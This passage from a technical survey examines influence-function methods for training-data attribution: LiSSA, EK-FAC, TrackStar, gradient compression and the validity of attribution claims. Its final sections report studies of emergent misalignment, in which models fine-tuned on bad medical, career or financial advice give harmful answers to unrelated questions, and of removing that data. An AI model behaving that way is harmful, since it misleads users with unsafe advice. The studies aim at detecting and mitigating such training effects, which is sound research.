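*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* avoids both the inverse matrix and the training history. Its method adds random noise to the parameters while gradient descent and a pull towards the trained values keep them close to where they started. It records the loss on every training example and query along the way. With the sign convention used here, the influence score is the covariance

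$$I(z_m, q) = \operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z_m, \theta),\, L(q, \theta)\big).$$

If the losses on a training example and a query tend to rise and fall together as the parameters vary, giving that example less weight should raise the loss on the query. Near an ordinary minimum, the sampled parameters roughly follow a normal distribution whose covariance matrix is proportional to the inverse of the damped Hessian. If the two losses are also close to linear there, the covariance between them is roughly proportional to the usual damped influence score. When these approximations fail, the covariance between the losses also includes higher-order effects.

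The experiments compared the Bayesian method with EK-FAC using a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and repeated the whole procedure for five seeds. The two methods had similar LDS values, and both did better than plain gradient similarity. EK-FAC was slightly better with larger training sets, though within the margin of error, and the Bayesian method was slightly better with smaller ones. EK-FAC was also better on Pythia-14M, a small language model, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of sampling the parameters of language models.

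EK-FAC and the Bayesian method performed similarly on CIFAR-10, although they have different sources of error. EK-FAC imposes a structure on the curvature matrix, while the Bayesian method depends on how well it samples. If that structure were the main limit on EK-FAC's performance in these networks, the Bayesian method should have done clearly better, unless sampling errors reduced its performance by about as much. The LDS values don't show whether the two methods gave similar scores to individual examples.

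EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method for small image networks. For the largest Pythia models, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster because it has no matrices to fit. The paper did not retrain models of that size, so it is unclear whether the faster method's scores were accurate.

### Correct rankings with the wrong size

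Influence estimates can rank removals well while understating all their effects. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that, in models other than neural networks, the estimated effects of removing groups of examples correlated highly with the actual effects but were consistently too small. For added examples, the estimates tend to be too large.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, explain the shortfall by comparing influence functions with a single step of Newton's method. Let $T$ be the set of removed examples, $g_i$ and $H_i$ the gradient and Hessian of example $i$'s loss, and $H$ in this case the sum of all the $H_i$ instead of their average. The two estimates of the change in the parameters are

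$$\text{influence: } H^{-1} \sum_{i \in T} g_i, \qquad \text{Newton step: } \Big(H - \sum_{i \in T} H_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_{i \in T} g_i.$$

The influence estimate and the Newton step differ only in the curvature they use. The influence estimate still includes the curvature from the removed examples, which limits how far the parameters move. In the model that fits one number to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the estimated change from removing the 10 is $-6/5 = -1.2$ with the influence formula and $-6/4 = -1.5$ with the Newton step. The Newton step is exact here, as it always is when the loss is quadratic.

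For a single example in a linear regression, the Newton step equals the influence estimate divided by $1 - h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the fit at that example depends on the example itself. If all examples have similar leverage, this correction multiplies every estimate by about the same factor and the ranking stays the same, but the ranking can change if leverage varies. An example with an estimated effect of 1.0 and leverage 0.1 has a true effect of 1.11, while one with an estimate of 0.8 and leverage 0.5 has a true effect of 1.6.

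Rubinstein and Hopkins work out how the errors grow for logistic regression with $n$ training examples, $d$ normally distributed features and $k$ randomly removed examples. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the average error of the Newton step is $kd/n^2$, and the average distance between the two estimates is

$$\frac{(k + d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2}.$$

Removing the group typically moves the parameters by about $\sqrt{kd}/n$. Dividing the difference between the two estimates by this gives a relative difference of about $(k + d)/n$, where $k/n$ is the share of the data removed and $d/n$ is the average leverage. Influence functions therefore understate effects most when the group is large or the model has many parameters for the amount of data. The theorem covers only cases where $k$ and $d$ are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, so the shortfall is tiny, but the two authors expect the same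 pattern for random removals beyond that range.

The Newton step is rarely practical for large models because it needs a new inverse Hessian for every group of removed examples, whereas influence functions can reuse one. Choi and colleagues' correction for the PBRF works on the same principle, since it restores the missing curvature of the removed examples.

The 2019 study notes that the direction of its errors need not hold in general, and Koh and Liang found the opposite for a support vector machine, where the estimates were much too large. The machine's loss consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the formula misses curvature that affects retraining. Replacing the kink with a smooth bend gave predictions that closely matched retraining, with a Pearson correlation of 0.95.

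In neural networks, errors of scale can be much larger. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of EK-FAC and of TRAK, another gradient-based method, to plot them beside the measured losses, because they were not of the right order of magnitude. MAGIC's predictions needed no rescaling. Removing 1% of the data changes the average curvature by only about 1%, so the group's size can't explain such an error. High leverage might explain it, because a network can have a leverage close to 1 on an example it memorizes, and at 0.9 the influence estimate would be ten times too small. Heavy damping also shrinks the scores. Ilyas and Engstrom's comparison doesn't separate these causes, so an EK-FAC score from such a network should not be treated as a predicted change in loss unless retraining has established its scale.

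## How far rankings agree in language models

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times to check influence scores is too expensive, so researchers compare methods with one another or test whether a method retrieves text that ought to matter for the query. Storing a full gradient for each of several million sentences would take too much space, so many methods compress the gradients, and some scale them to equal length. Two rankings can differ because of the compression or scaling, even if both methods treat curvature in the same way.

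### Three scores from compressed gradients

Sindlinger and colleagues compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC on models of the GPT-2 type. For each layer, the gradient is a matrix $V$ with one row per output and one column per input. They shrink it from both sides,

$$\hat V = P_S\, V\, P_A^\top,$$

where $P_S$ and $P_A$ have 64 rows each and random entries of +1 and −1. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4.2 million weights, but its compressed gradient has only 4,096 numbers. Joining the layers gives one vector per sentence. After a further transformation for curvature, which turns it into a vector $w$, the score is a cosine:

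$$\cos(w_q, w_m) = \frac{w_q^\top w_m}{\lVert w_q\rVert\,\lVert w_m\rVert}.$$

If $w = C^{-1/2}g$ for a curvature matrix $C$, the numerator is $g_q^\top C^{-1} g_m$, the usual influence score.

Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature, so $w$ is the compressed gradient. It takes the least compute of the three because it needs no preliminary pass over the training data.

TrackStar estimates curvature from the compressed gradients. It averages their outer products over the training sentences and, separately, over the queries, then mixes the two matrices:

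$$C = \alpha\, C_{\text{query}} + (1-\alpha)\, C_{\text{train}}.$$

The method chooses $\alpha$ to reduce the weight of the 1,000 directions most prominent in the queries. The gradients come from the actual next words, not from words sampled from the model's predictions, so $C$ is a compressed version of the empirical Fisher, which Grosse and colleagues warned against. Because of the mixing, a sentence's score for one query depends on which other queries the user includes. The original TrackStar also divides gradients by a running average from the optimizer, a step that Sindlinger and colleagues omit.

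For K-FAC, they compute the matrices $A$ and $S$ at full size and fold their inverse square roots into the compression:

$$\hat V = \big(P_S S^{-1/2}\big)\, V\, \big(P_A A^{-1/2}\big)^\top.$$

This is fast because it never forms a transformed gradient at full size. But each of the two matrices needs its own damping, set to a tenth of its mean eigenvalue, and the formula can't use EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues.

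### What random projection and normalization change

Random projection is usually justified by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that the projection roughly preserves distances and inner products. If a single random matrix reduced two unrelated gradients to 4,096 numbers, their cosine would typically be off by about 0.016. Compressing from both sides takes less computation but can be noisier. If two gradients share the same layer inputs but have unrelated output gradients, the error is about 0.125, because only the 64 rows on the output side distinguish them. Much of this noise should average out over many tokens and layers.

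A compression that preserves inner products between gradients can still distort influence scores if the method inverts a compressed curvature matrix. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and that a query and a training example both have the gradient (0, 1). Their influence score is 1. Adding the two coordinates of each gradient compresses it to a single number. The product of the compressed gradients is still 1, but the compressed curvature is 101 because the sum mixes the steep direction with the flat one, so the score falls to about 0.01.

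Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, work out how large the compressed vectors must be to prevent this. Without damping, the compression must keep every direction with nonzero curvature distinct, which in a large network usually takes about as many numbers as there are training examples. With damping, the required size depends on the effective dimension,

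$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{h_j}{h_j + \lambda},$$

where $h_j$ are the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix. A direction counts as almost 1 if its curvature is far above $\lambda$ and almost 0 if it is far below. For a relative error $\varepsilon$, the vectors need on the order of $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ numbers.

The effective dimension is at most the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the damping $\lambda$. Klochkov and Liu estimate this sum at about 12,000 for OPT, so the effective dimension is at most about 2,400 at damping 5.0 and 240,000 at damping 0.05. Weaker damping therefore makes compression harder, just as it makes LiSSA harder.

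These results concern TrackStar more than K-FAC. TrackStar inverts a matrix estimated after compression, and Sindlinger and colleagues list no damping for it. With 4,096 numbers per layer and five million sentences, the guarantee almost certainly does not apply. Their K-FAC inverts the curvature before compressing, so the compression only has to preserve inner products. However, the guarantee is for all possible gradients, so a method outside it may still rank typical sentences well.

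Normalization can change rankings just as much. In the three-example calculation used for LiSSA, the plain gradient products were 10, 1 and 0.2, and the exact influence scores were 0.10, 0.91 and 1.82, in the opposite order. After normalization, gradient similarity gives all three examples 0.58, while the version with curvature gives 0.03, 0.30 and 0.95. Normalization has turned the gradient ranking into a tie without changing how either method treats curvature. A correlation between normalized scores therefore doesn't measure how closely the original influence scores agree.

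### Paraphrases and unrelated sentences

Klochkov and Liu used this kind of normalized score in their paraphrase test on OPT, where curvature made paraphrases stand out from unrelated sentences. They computed the scores with curvature using 1,000 steps of LiSSA. A language model wrote all ten pairs of sentences. One pair describes the Mona Lisa as "one of the most famous paintings in the world" and as one of the most renowned artworks globally.

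To see how curvature can have this effect, suppose that every gradient has a large component of 3 in one steep direction, with curvature 95, and that the rest lies in two flat directions:

| Sentence | Gradient | Similarity to the original, plain | Similarity to the original, with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | (3, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Unrelated | (3, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.31 |

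Klochkov and Liu suggest that the steep directions represent general features such as sentence structure, and the flat ones represent more specific content. They compare the effect to TF-IDF, a formula from document search that gives less weight to words found in many documents. They show that, for a model that treats text as an unordered collection of words, influence scores reduce to a form of TF-IDF.

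Their test supports the claim that curvature changes which sentences look similar, but is weaker evidence that this similarity reflects meaning. Most paraphrases repeat the original's names and dates, such as the Eiffel Tower, Paris and 1889, so matching rare words would also pair them with their originals. The sample is also small, with only ten pairs.

### Grammar and facts in GPT-2 models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the three methods on text whose importance they could check by retraining. They trained one model on a full corpus and another from scratch without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. They reasoned that a good method should rank the removed sentences highly for these queries.

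The models had 125 million or 356 million parameters and learned from between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text. Sindlinger and colleagues studied four grammatical phenomena:

- "There" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".
- Reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself".
- Word order in questions ("wh-islands"), as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?".
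- Negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation.

Each query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one. The methods scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, which should cancel whatever the two have in common. The table gives each method's precision in the top ten for the largest model, meaning the percentage of its ten highest-ranked training sentences that had the property.

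| Phenomenon | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Queries kept | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifier | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Question word order | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

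K-FAC did best on all four phenomena. Gradient similarity retrieved more than twice as many target sentences as TrackStar for question word order, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe it as consistently the weakest method.

These percentages limit how much the lists can overlap. For question word order, K-FAC's top ten contained on average 3.5 more target sentences than TrackStar's, so on average at least 3.5 of its ten sentences were missing from TrackStar's list, and the two lists shared at most 65%. For "there" with a quantifier, the limit is 92%, but the true overlap could be much lower, because thousands of sentences may have the property and the two methods could pick different ones.

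The methods ranked differently for facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. The target sentences were those that mentioned both entities in the fact. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind and gradient similarity last. No method's precision exceeded 35% for the 52 facts from the openly licensed corpus, or 26% for the 261 facts from a model trained on Wikipedia.

TrackStar's unusual results may come from how it uses the queries. It gives less weight to directions common to all queries. Factual queries share templates such as "X was born in Y", so this would leave more weight on the names. In queries about word order, however, the common structure is the relevant part. This doesn't explain why TrackStar did better than gradient similarity on reflexive pronouns, whose queries also share a structure. Varying the number of directions that lose weight would test the explanation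 directly, but Sindlinger and colleagues did not try other settings for TrackStar.

Precision in the top ten is also an imperfect measure of influence. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns because Sindlinger and colleagues had identified the target sentences by the pronouns they contain. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn reflexives, but it counts as a mistake. Most of the sentences K-FAC retrieved that lacked the target property had some related feature. For Wikipedia facts, 66% of its top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both.

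The labels also contain errors. In a manual check, 38% of the sentences that the filter selected for question word order did not have the construction, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that did. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model with only one random seed, so some differences between methods might not recur in another run. K-FAC leads TrackStar on negative polarity items by about 19 sentences out of 330.

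### Three ways to compute K-FAC

Two people who both report K-FAC scores may have computed them differently. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of applying the method:

- Query batching, which Grosse and colleagues introduced, keeps the training gradients at full size. It scores a batch of queries in one pass over the data and saves memory by storing each query's transformed gradient as a low-rank matrix, here of rank 32.
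- The sketched version transforms each gradient at full size and then compresses it.
- The fused version, used for the main results, does both in one step.

For each phenomenon, 500,000 candidate sentences were scored for 16 query pairs, and the results were correlated. K-FAC and EK-FAC had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 when applied in the same way. The sketched and fused versions had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. Query batching had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others, but Pearson correlations of 0.55 to 0.85.

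Despite these low correlations, query batching retrieved target sentences almost as well as the best version. Its precision in the top ten was always lower, but by at most 6 percentage points, or about ten sentences out of 160. Both results are possible because Sindlinger and colleagues computed the correlations only among sentences with the target property. Two versions can order these sentences differently and still rank many of them above the rest of the corpus. The choice of version might therefore make no noticeable difference to someone looking for examples of reflexive pronouns, but it could change which document appears to have taught the model a construction.

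Query batching isn't necessarily the inaccurate version just because it disagrees with the other two. Those two both compress the training gradients at random, which query batching doesn't do, and they would share the resulting errors if they used the same random matrices. Running the sketched version twice with different random matrices would measure this noise, and raising the rank from 32 would show how much error the low-rank step adds. Sindlinger and colleagues treat the comparison as a rough indication because it has only 16 query pairs per phenomenon.

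A larger test covered all the queries but left out query batching, which required too much computation. Average precision over the four phenomena was 56.1% for sketched EK-FAC, 55.9% for sketched K-FAC and 54.1% for fused K-FAC. By this measure, the eigenvalue correction's gain of 0.2 percentage points hardly justifies its extra pass over the data.

### Why K-FAC looked worse in small networks

That conclusion seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' results on digit networks, where the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC caused 41% to 60% of the error in the inverse. Part of the conflict comes from the difference in measures. The error that Hong and colleagues measured can be large even when the ranking is perfect, and their percentages give shares of the total error, not its size.

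Damping probably contributes too. Suppose K-FAC estimates the curvature in some direction as 0.02 and EK-FAC as 0.005. Without damping, their inverses differ by a factor of four, but with damping of 0.1 they differ by only 14%. Hong and colleagues used no damping and dropped only the directions with very small eigenvalues. Sindlinger and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, which exceeds most eigenvalues if a few large ones dominate the mean. Reducing it to a hundredth of the mean changed precision by less than four points and did not produce a large gap between K-FAC and EK-FAC. This suggests that damping is not the whole explanation, though even the lower value may exceed the curvature in most directions.

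The networks also differed in size and training data. The digit networks had layers of 16 units and were trained on 1,617 images, while the language models had layers of 768 or 1,024 units and were trained on far more text. In wide layers, inputs and output gradients may be closer to independent, as K-FAC assumes, but neither study tested this. Finally, K-FAC and EK-FAC use the same principal directions and ignore the same links between layers. The correlation of 0.97 between them shows that the eigenvalue correction made little difference, but comparing the two methods can't detect errors they share. Only Hong and colleagues compared the scores with retrained networks.

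### Rank correlations in fine-tuned models

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, correlated the scores of 12 methods directly. They fine-tuned seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, giving 35 models. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For each model, they used every method to score the same 1,000 randomly chosen documents. Four methods used gradients, one of them with a curvature correction, and the others used the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words.

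Correlations between gradient methods and embedding methods were negligible, as were those between plain gradient similarity and the curvature-corrected score. Yet plain gradient similarity was good at predicting which of two documents the curvature-corrected score would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can disagree over a full ranking and still agree on the relative importance of individual documents.

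The arithmetic doesn't support this reading. Kendall's τ is already a measure of agreement on pairs, and if two methods order 75% of pairs alike, τ is 0.5. To predict the order, Schoenegger and Roth fitted a logistic regression for each query, with the difference between one method's scores as its only input. Such a model can do little more than copy the first method's order or reverse it, so its accuracy is about

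$$\frac{1 + |\tau|}{2}.$$

The absolute value matters because the regression can turn a reversed ranking into a correct prediction. An accuracy of 0.75 requires τ to be about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average τ is close to zero while the average accuracy is high, the two methods must agree on some queries and give reversed rankings on others, unless the two tests used different versions of the score. The corrected score's formula has a minus sign that the plain one lacks, but this doesn't explain the near-zero average, because a consistent sign difference would make the correlation strongly negative. Reporting τ separately for each query would show whether its sign varies between queries.

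The curvature correction was also a weak one. It came from DataInf, a method that replaces the inverse of an average matrix with an average of inverses. With $g_i$ for the gradient of training example $i$, the corrected query gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,(\mathbf{I} - M)\,v, \qquad M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \lVert g_i \rVert^2}.$$

The eigenvalues of $M$ add up to less than 1, so the correction can nearly remove one direction, or reduce ten directions by about 10% each, but it can't suppress many steep directions as an exact inverse would. If the correction changed the ranking substantially, most training gradients must share a dominant direction. These correlations do not measure how closely gradient similarity would agree with EK-FAC or LiSSA.

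### Differences that have nothing to do with curvature

Two methods can also disagree because they start from different gradients. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. They then measured the share of these documents that each method recovered.

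For one kind of fact, EK-FAC recovered 70% of the sources when one document taught each fact, and TRAK, which compresses gradients, recovered about 90%. With 50 documents per fact, EK-FAC recovered 45% and TRAK less than 10%. So which method recovered more sources depended on how often the training data repeated a fact.

Yu and colleagues traced many of the failures to the loss. If the model assigns probability $p$ to a token, the gradients of the usual cross-entropy loss and of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are related by

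$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1 - p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

Cross-entropy scales a token's log-odds gradient by 0.01 when the model predicts the token with probability 0.99, and by 0.5 when the probability is 0.5. Words that state a fact the model has learned well therefore contribute almost nothing to the score, and averaging over the whole document reduces their contribution further.

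In a test with 50 documents per fact and added distractors, plain gradient products recovered 1% of the sources. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, and switching to log-odds alone raised it to 35%. Together, the two changes raised it to 100% without using curvature. In the same setting, EK-FAC with the usual loss recovered less than half of the sources.

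Using the log-odds loss changes what the score estimates, because the model was still trained with cross-entropy. Even so, on a separate benchmark of real facts, log-odds gradients improved retraining test results for every method Yu and colleagues tried, by a factor of up to 4.9. Comparisons of curvature approximations therefore need to keep the loss and the treatment of tokens fixed, because changing either may affect the results more than changing the approximation does.

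## What disagreement means for claims about training data

Suppose a fine-tuned language model tells a user that a certain medicine is safe to take with alcohol. LiSSA gives the highest influence score to a forum post, while EK-FAC gives it to a page from a leaflet. How much this disagreement matters depends on what an investigator wants to claim about the top-ranked document.

### Three claims behind a high score

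The local claim is that giving the document slightly less weight, starting from the trained network, would make this answer less likely. An influence score estimates this effect. Evidence for the claim comes from solving the linear system accurately, or from running the PBRF to convergence with a small change in weight.

The counterfactual claim is that a network trained without the document would have answered differently. Testing this claim requires retraining the network enough times to separate the document's effect from variation between random seeds.

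The explanatory claim is that the document's content accounts for the answer, for example because P contains the false statement that the medicine is safe. To test this, one can correct the statement in one copy of the training set, paraphrase it in another, and train a model on each copy. If the content matters, the correction should change the answer and the paraphrase should not.

Post P's content can explain the model's answer even if removing P from the training data wouldn't change that answer, and the reverse can also be true. If a second post makes the same false statement, removing P may change nothing, even though P's content explains the answer as well as the second post's does. In other cases, removing P might change the answer only because P taught the model to reply in one short sentence, regardless of what that sentence said.

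Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared the effects of deleting and correcting bad training data on emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated questions. He fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter language model on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, after which 28.5% of its coherent answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. Deleting a random quarter of the bad medical answers from the training data lowered the rate to 26.8%, which could not be distinguished from no change with three seeds. Replacing those same answers with correct answers to the same questions lowered it to 19.5%.

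The bad advice caused the behaviour, but most of it was redundant, so deleting a quarter had little effect. The correction also added good advice, which accounts for part of its benefit. When Epifano deleted the same rows and added correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%. Paraphrasing a tenth of the bad answers, with instructions to keep their claims, gave a rate of 29.6%, which is also indistinguishable from no change. These results support the explanatory claim for bad medical advice as a group, but not for any single answer.

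### Why agreement supports at most the local claim

LiSSA and EK-FAC both use the trained network and its training data. Neither uses the initial parameters, although the result of retraining can depend on them.

In the two-parameter model that illustrated the warm-start gap, training on examples A and B ends at (2, 0) from any starting point. Without B, training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), but training from (1, −1) still ends at (2, 0). Removing B therefore changes the result of only one of the two runs, although both used the same data and produced the same network. Any method that uses only the final network and the data must give B the same score in both cases, so even perfect agreement between such methods cannot establish whether training without B would have produced a different network.

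Agreement does not fully establish the local claim either, because the methods can share an error. Stopping LiSSA early and using EK-FAC both act somewhat like extra damping in the flattest directions, so the two can rank training examples in the same order even when the exact solution would reverse it.

A further problem for the explanatory claim is that a document's gradient combines the effects of its topic, format and wording. In their grammar tests, Sindlinger and colleagues had to subtract the influence on an incorrect sentence to find text relevant to reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items. For the other two constructions and for facts, the correct sentence alone gave a similar ranking. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the individual query with a direction inside the network that represents a concept. This aims the score at a chosen trait, but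 testing whether a document's content causes that trait still requires changing the content.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The first step is to check that both methods use the same loss, sign convention, layers, normalization and damping. Researchers can then change one factor at a time.

| What to change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| LiSSA's number of steps and batch size | solver error |
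| Damping, in both methods | whether the ranking depends on the question |
| Size of the reweighting in a PBRF run | linearization error |
| Curvature model | error from EK-FAC's simplified matrix |
| Training seed | differences between training runs |

To apply these checks to P and Q, suppose that only one small layer matters, and that it has the curvature matrix used earlier to show what EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction can't repair:

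$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 8 \\ 8 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{EK-FAC's version} = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query gradient is (1, 1), and the gradients of P and Q are (0, 1) and (2, 1). LiSSA starts from zero and samples enough data to make its noise negligible. Its step size is 0.04 at damping 0.1.

| Method | Damping | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | – | 1 | 3 |
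| LiSSA, 5 steps | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| LiSSA, 100 steps | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| EK-FAC | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| LiSSA, converged | 10 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| EK-FAC | 10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

LiSSA's scores are the same to two decimals after 100 and 200 steps, so stopping LiSSA too early doesn't explain the disagreement. In a real network, the user would also repeat the run with new and larger batches. After only 5 steps, LiSSA would have agreed with EK-FAC in ranking Q first, although the exact solution does not.

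The curvature model causes the disagreement here. Multiplying a method's output vector by the true $G + \lambda\mathbf{I}$ should return the query gradient, (1, 1). LiSSA's vector gives this gradient to within 0.001, while EK-FAC's gives (2.57, 1.40). The test is less sensitive in flat directions, where the error in the solution can be up to $1/\lambda$ times the error in the returned gradient. Another option is to refine EK-FAC's solution with ASTRA, which should move Q's score from 0.30 towards 0.16.

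Raising the damping to 10 makes the methods agree that Q ranks first, as it does under the plain gradient products. They agree because the correct ranking has changed, not because EK-FAC has become more accurate. Stronger damping holds the network closer to its current parameters, and the exact solution ranks P first at any damping below 3 and Q first above it. The user should therefore choose the damping before seeing which document ranks first.

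To check for linearization error, the user can compute the PBRF for each document at two reweighting sizes, as suggested earlier for the ImageNet photographs. If Q overtakes P at full removal, the local ranking is correct but doesn't extend to removal under the PBRF objective.

Finally, the user can fine-tune the model again with several seeds and recompute the scores. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between the influence scores of models that differed only in their seed. So two approximations that correlate at 0.8 on one network differ about as much as one approximation does between training runs. If P leads Q in only three of five runs, its lead depends on the particular network and is weak evidence about the dataset.

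If P passes these checks, the user can say that P has more local influence than Q on this answer at this damping. The user would need to retrain the model without P to show that it would have answered correctly.

### Detecting mislabelled examples

Some researchers judge influence scores by whether they help with a practical task. Bae and colleagues, for instance, tested self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss, and found that it helped to find randomly relabelled digits.

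Mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients, and self-influence grows with the square of the gradient's length. If a two-class network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the label of a correctly labelled example and 0.5 to the label of a mislabelled one, the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the logits is 2,500 times as large for the mislabelled example. Moderate errors in the curvature will rarely outweigh a difference this large.

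The test also covers only self-influence scores. With 6,000 training examples, these make up 6,000 of the 36 million scores for the influence of one example on another or on itself. The test provides no direct evidence about whether P influenced an answer to someone else's question.

Zhu and Cangelosi ran a similar test in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. They changed 10% of the labels in four image datasets, retrained, and found that self-influence helped to locate the errors. In the original MNIST data, they judged 16 of the 20 highest-scoring digits to be mislabelled or ambiguous. Their LDS ranged from 0.43 on photographs of food to 0.50 on MNIST. A rank correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the ranks, so scores that work well for finding label errors can still fail to predict much of what happens in retraining.

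The conclusion that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's in large models comes from derived error bounds, not from running both methods on these tasks. LiSSA's bound shrinks with each additional step, while EK-FAC's depends only on how well its eigenvalues match the true ones.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the bounds. EK-FAC's error is fixed and LiSSA's shrinks as it takes more steps, so EK-FAC's is smaller only until LiSSA has taken enough of them. The bound for EK-FAC also assumes that its principal directions are the true ones. If they were, the corrected eigenvalues would be exact apart from sampling error, and EK-FAC would have almost no error. Its actual error comes mostly from wrong directions and missing links between layers, which the assumption excludes. In the example with P and Q, the error is 53% of the length of the correct vector.

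### Removing data behind emergent misalignment

Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues tried a harder task in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025). By Epifano's account, they scored examples of bad medical advice by their influence on misaligned answers, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained. This reduced misalignment about as much as removing the examples that a safety classifier flagged. Plain gradient products did as well as EK-FAC, so using curvature brought no practical benefit. They checked the ranking only by retraining on its top and bottom subsets.

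In a follow-up study, Paulo and colleagues examined the rest of the ranking. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice and sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions. A second model rated how well aligned each answer was. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was from the average for that question, so that features common to all the answers would largely cancel. They then retrained the model with 12 combinations of initialization and data order for each filter.

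| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Across three datasets, EK-FAC separated the examples only slightly better than the cosine similarity of compressed gradients. The two methods differ in normalization as well as curvature, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of curvature. For someone who only wants to filter such data, however, cosine similarity is nearly as good and needs less compute.

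The results also show that an example's effect depends on the rest of the data. Removing the least influential examples increased misalignment, which suggests that they had been reducing it. But training on only the least influential 5% made about 20% of answers misaligned, compared with less than 5% before fine-tuning. The same examples can therefore cause misalignment on their own but reduce it when mixed with more influential ones, and a single score per example cannot represent both effects.

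Rosser and Lee had less success with EK-FAC in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained the model. One method used a probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Another looked for documents whose activations shifted during fine-tuning in the same way as those for the harmful queries.

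| Method | Financial examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

Removing data selected by EK-FAC reduced misalignment by a third, but removing random data reduced it by a quarter. With about 800 answers per model, that gap is roughly one standard error. The two studies differ in their data and in how they built the query gradient, and either difference could explain why EK-FAC worked better for Paulo and colleagues.

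Rosser and Lee also tried to remove broader habits that a model had picked up in training as an assistant. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents generally did no better than random removal, except for refusals. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but filtering didn't make the model produce them less often. Training only on coding or reasoning problems produced many of the same habits, which suggests that no small group of documents was necessary for them. In such a case, even if the local scores were perfectly accurate, the counterfactual claim would be false for every document on the list.

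### Why a successful filter does not validate individual scores

A filter can work well even when most comparisons between individual examples are unreliable. Suppose that the effects of 6,000 examples add up, that scores and effects are jointly normal, and that they correlate at only 0.3. The 1,200 examples with the highest scores then have true effects that average 0.42 standard deviations above the mean. Their total effect is 504 standard deviations above the expected total for a random group of the same size, which would typically vary by about 31, so the filter clearly succeeds. But for two examples picked at random, the one with the higher score has the larger effect only 60% of the time.

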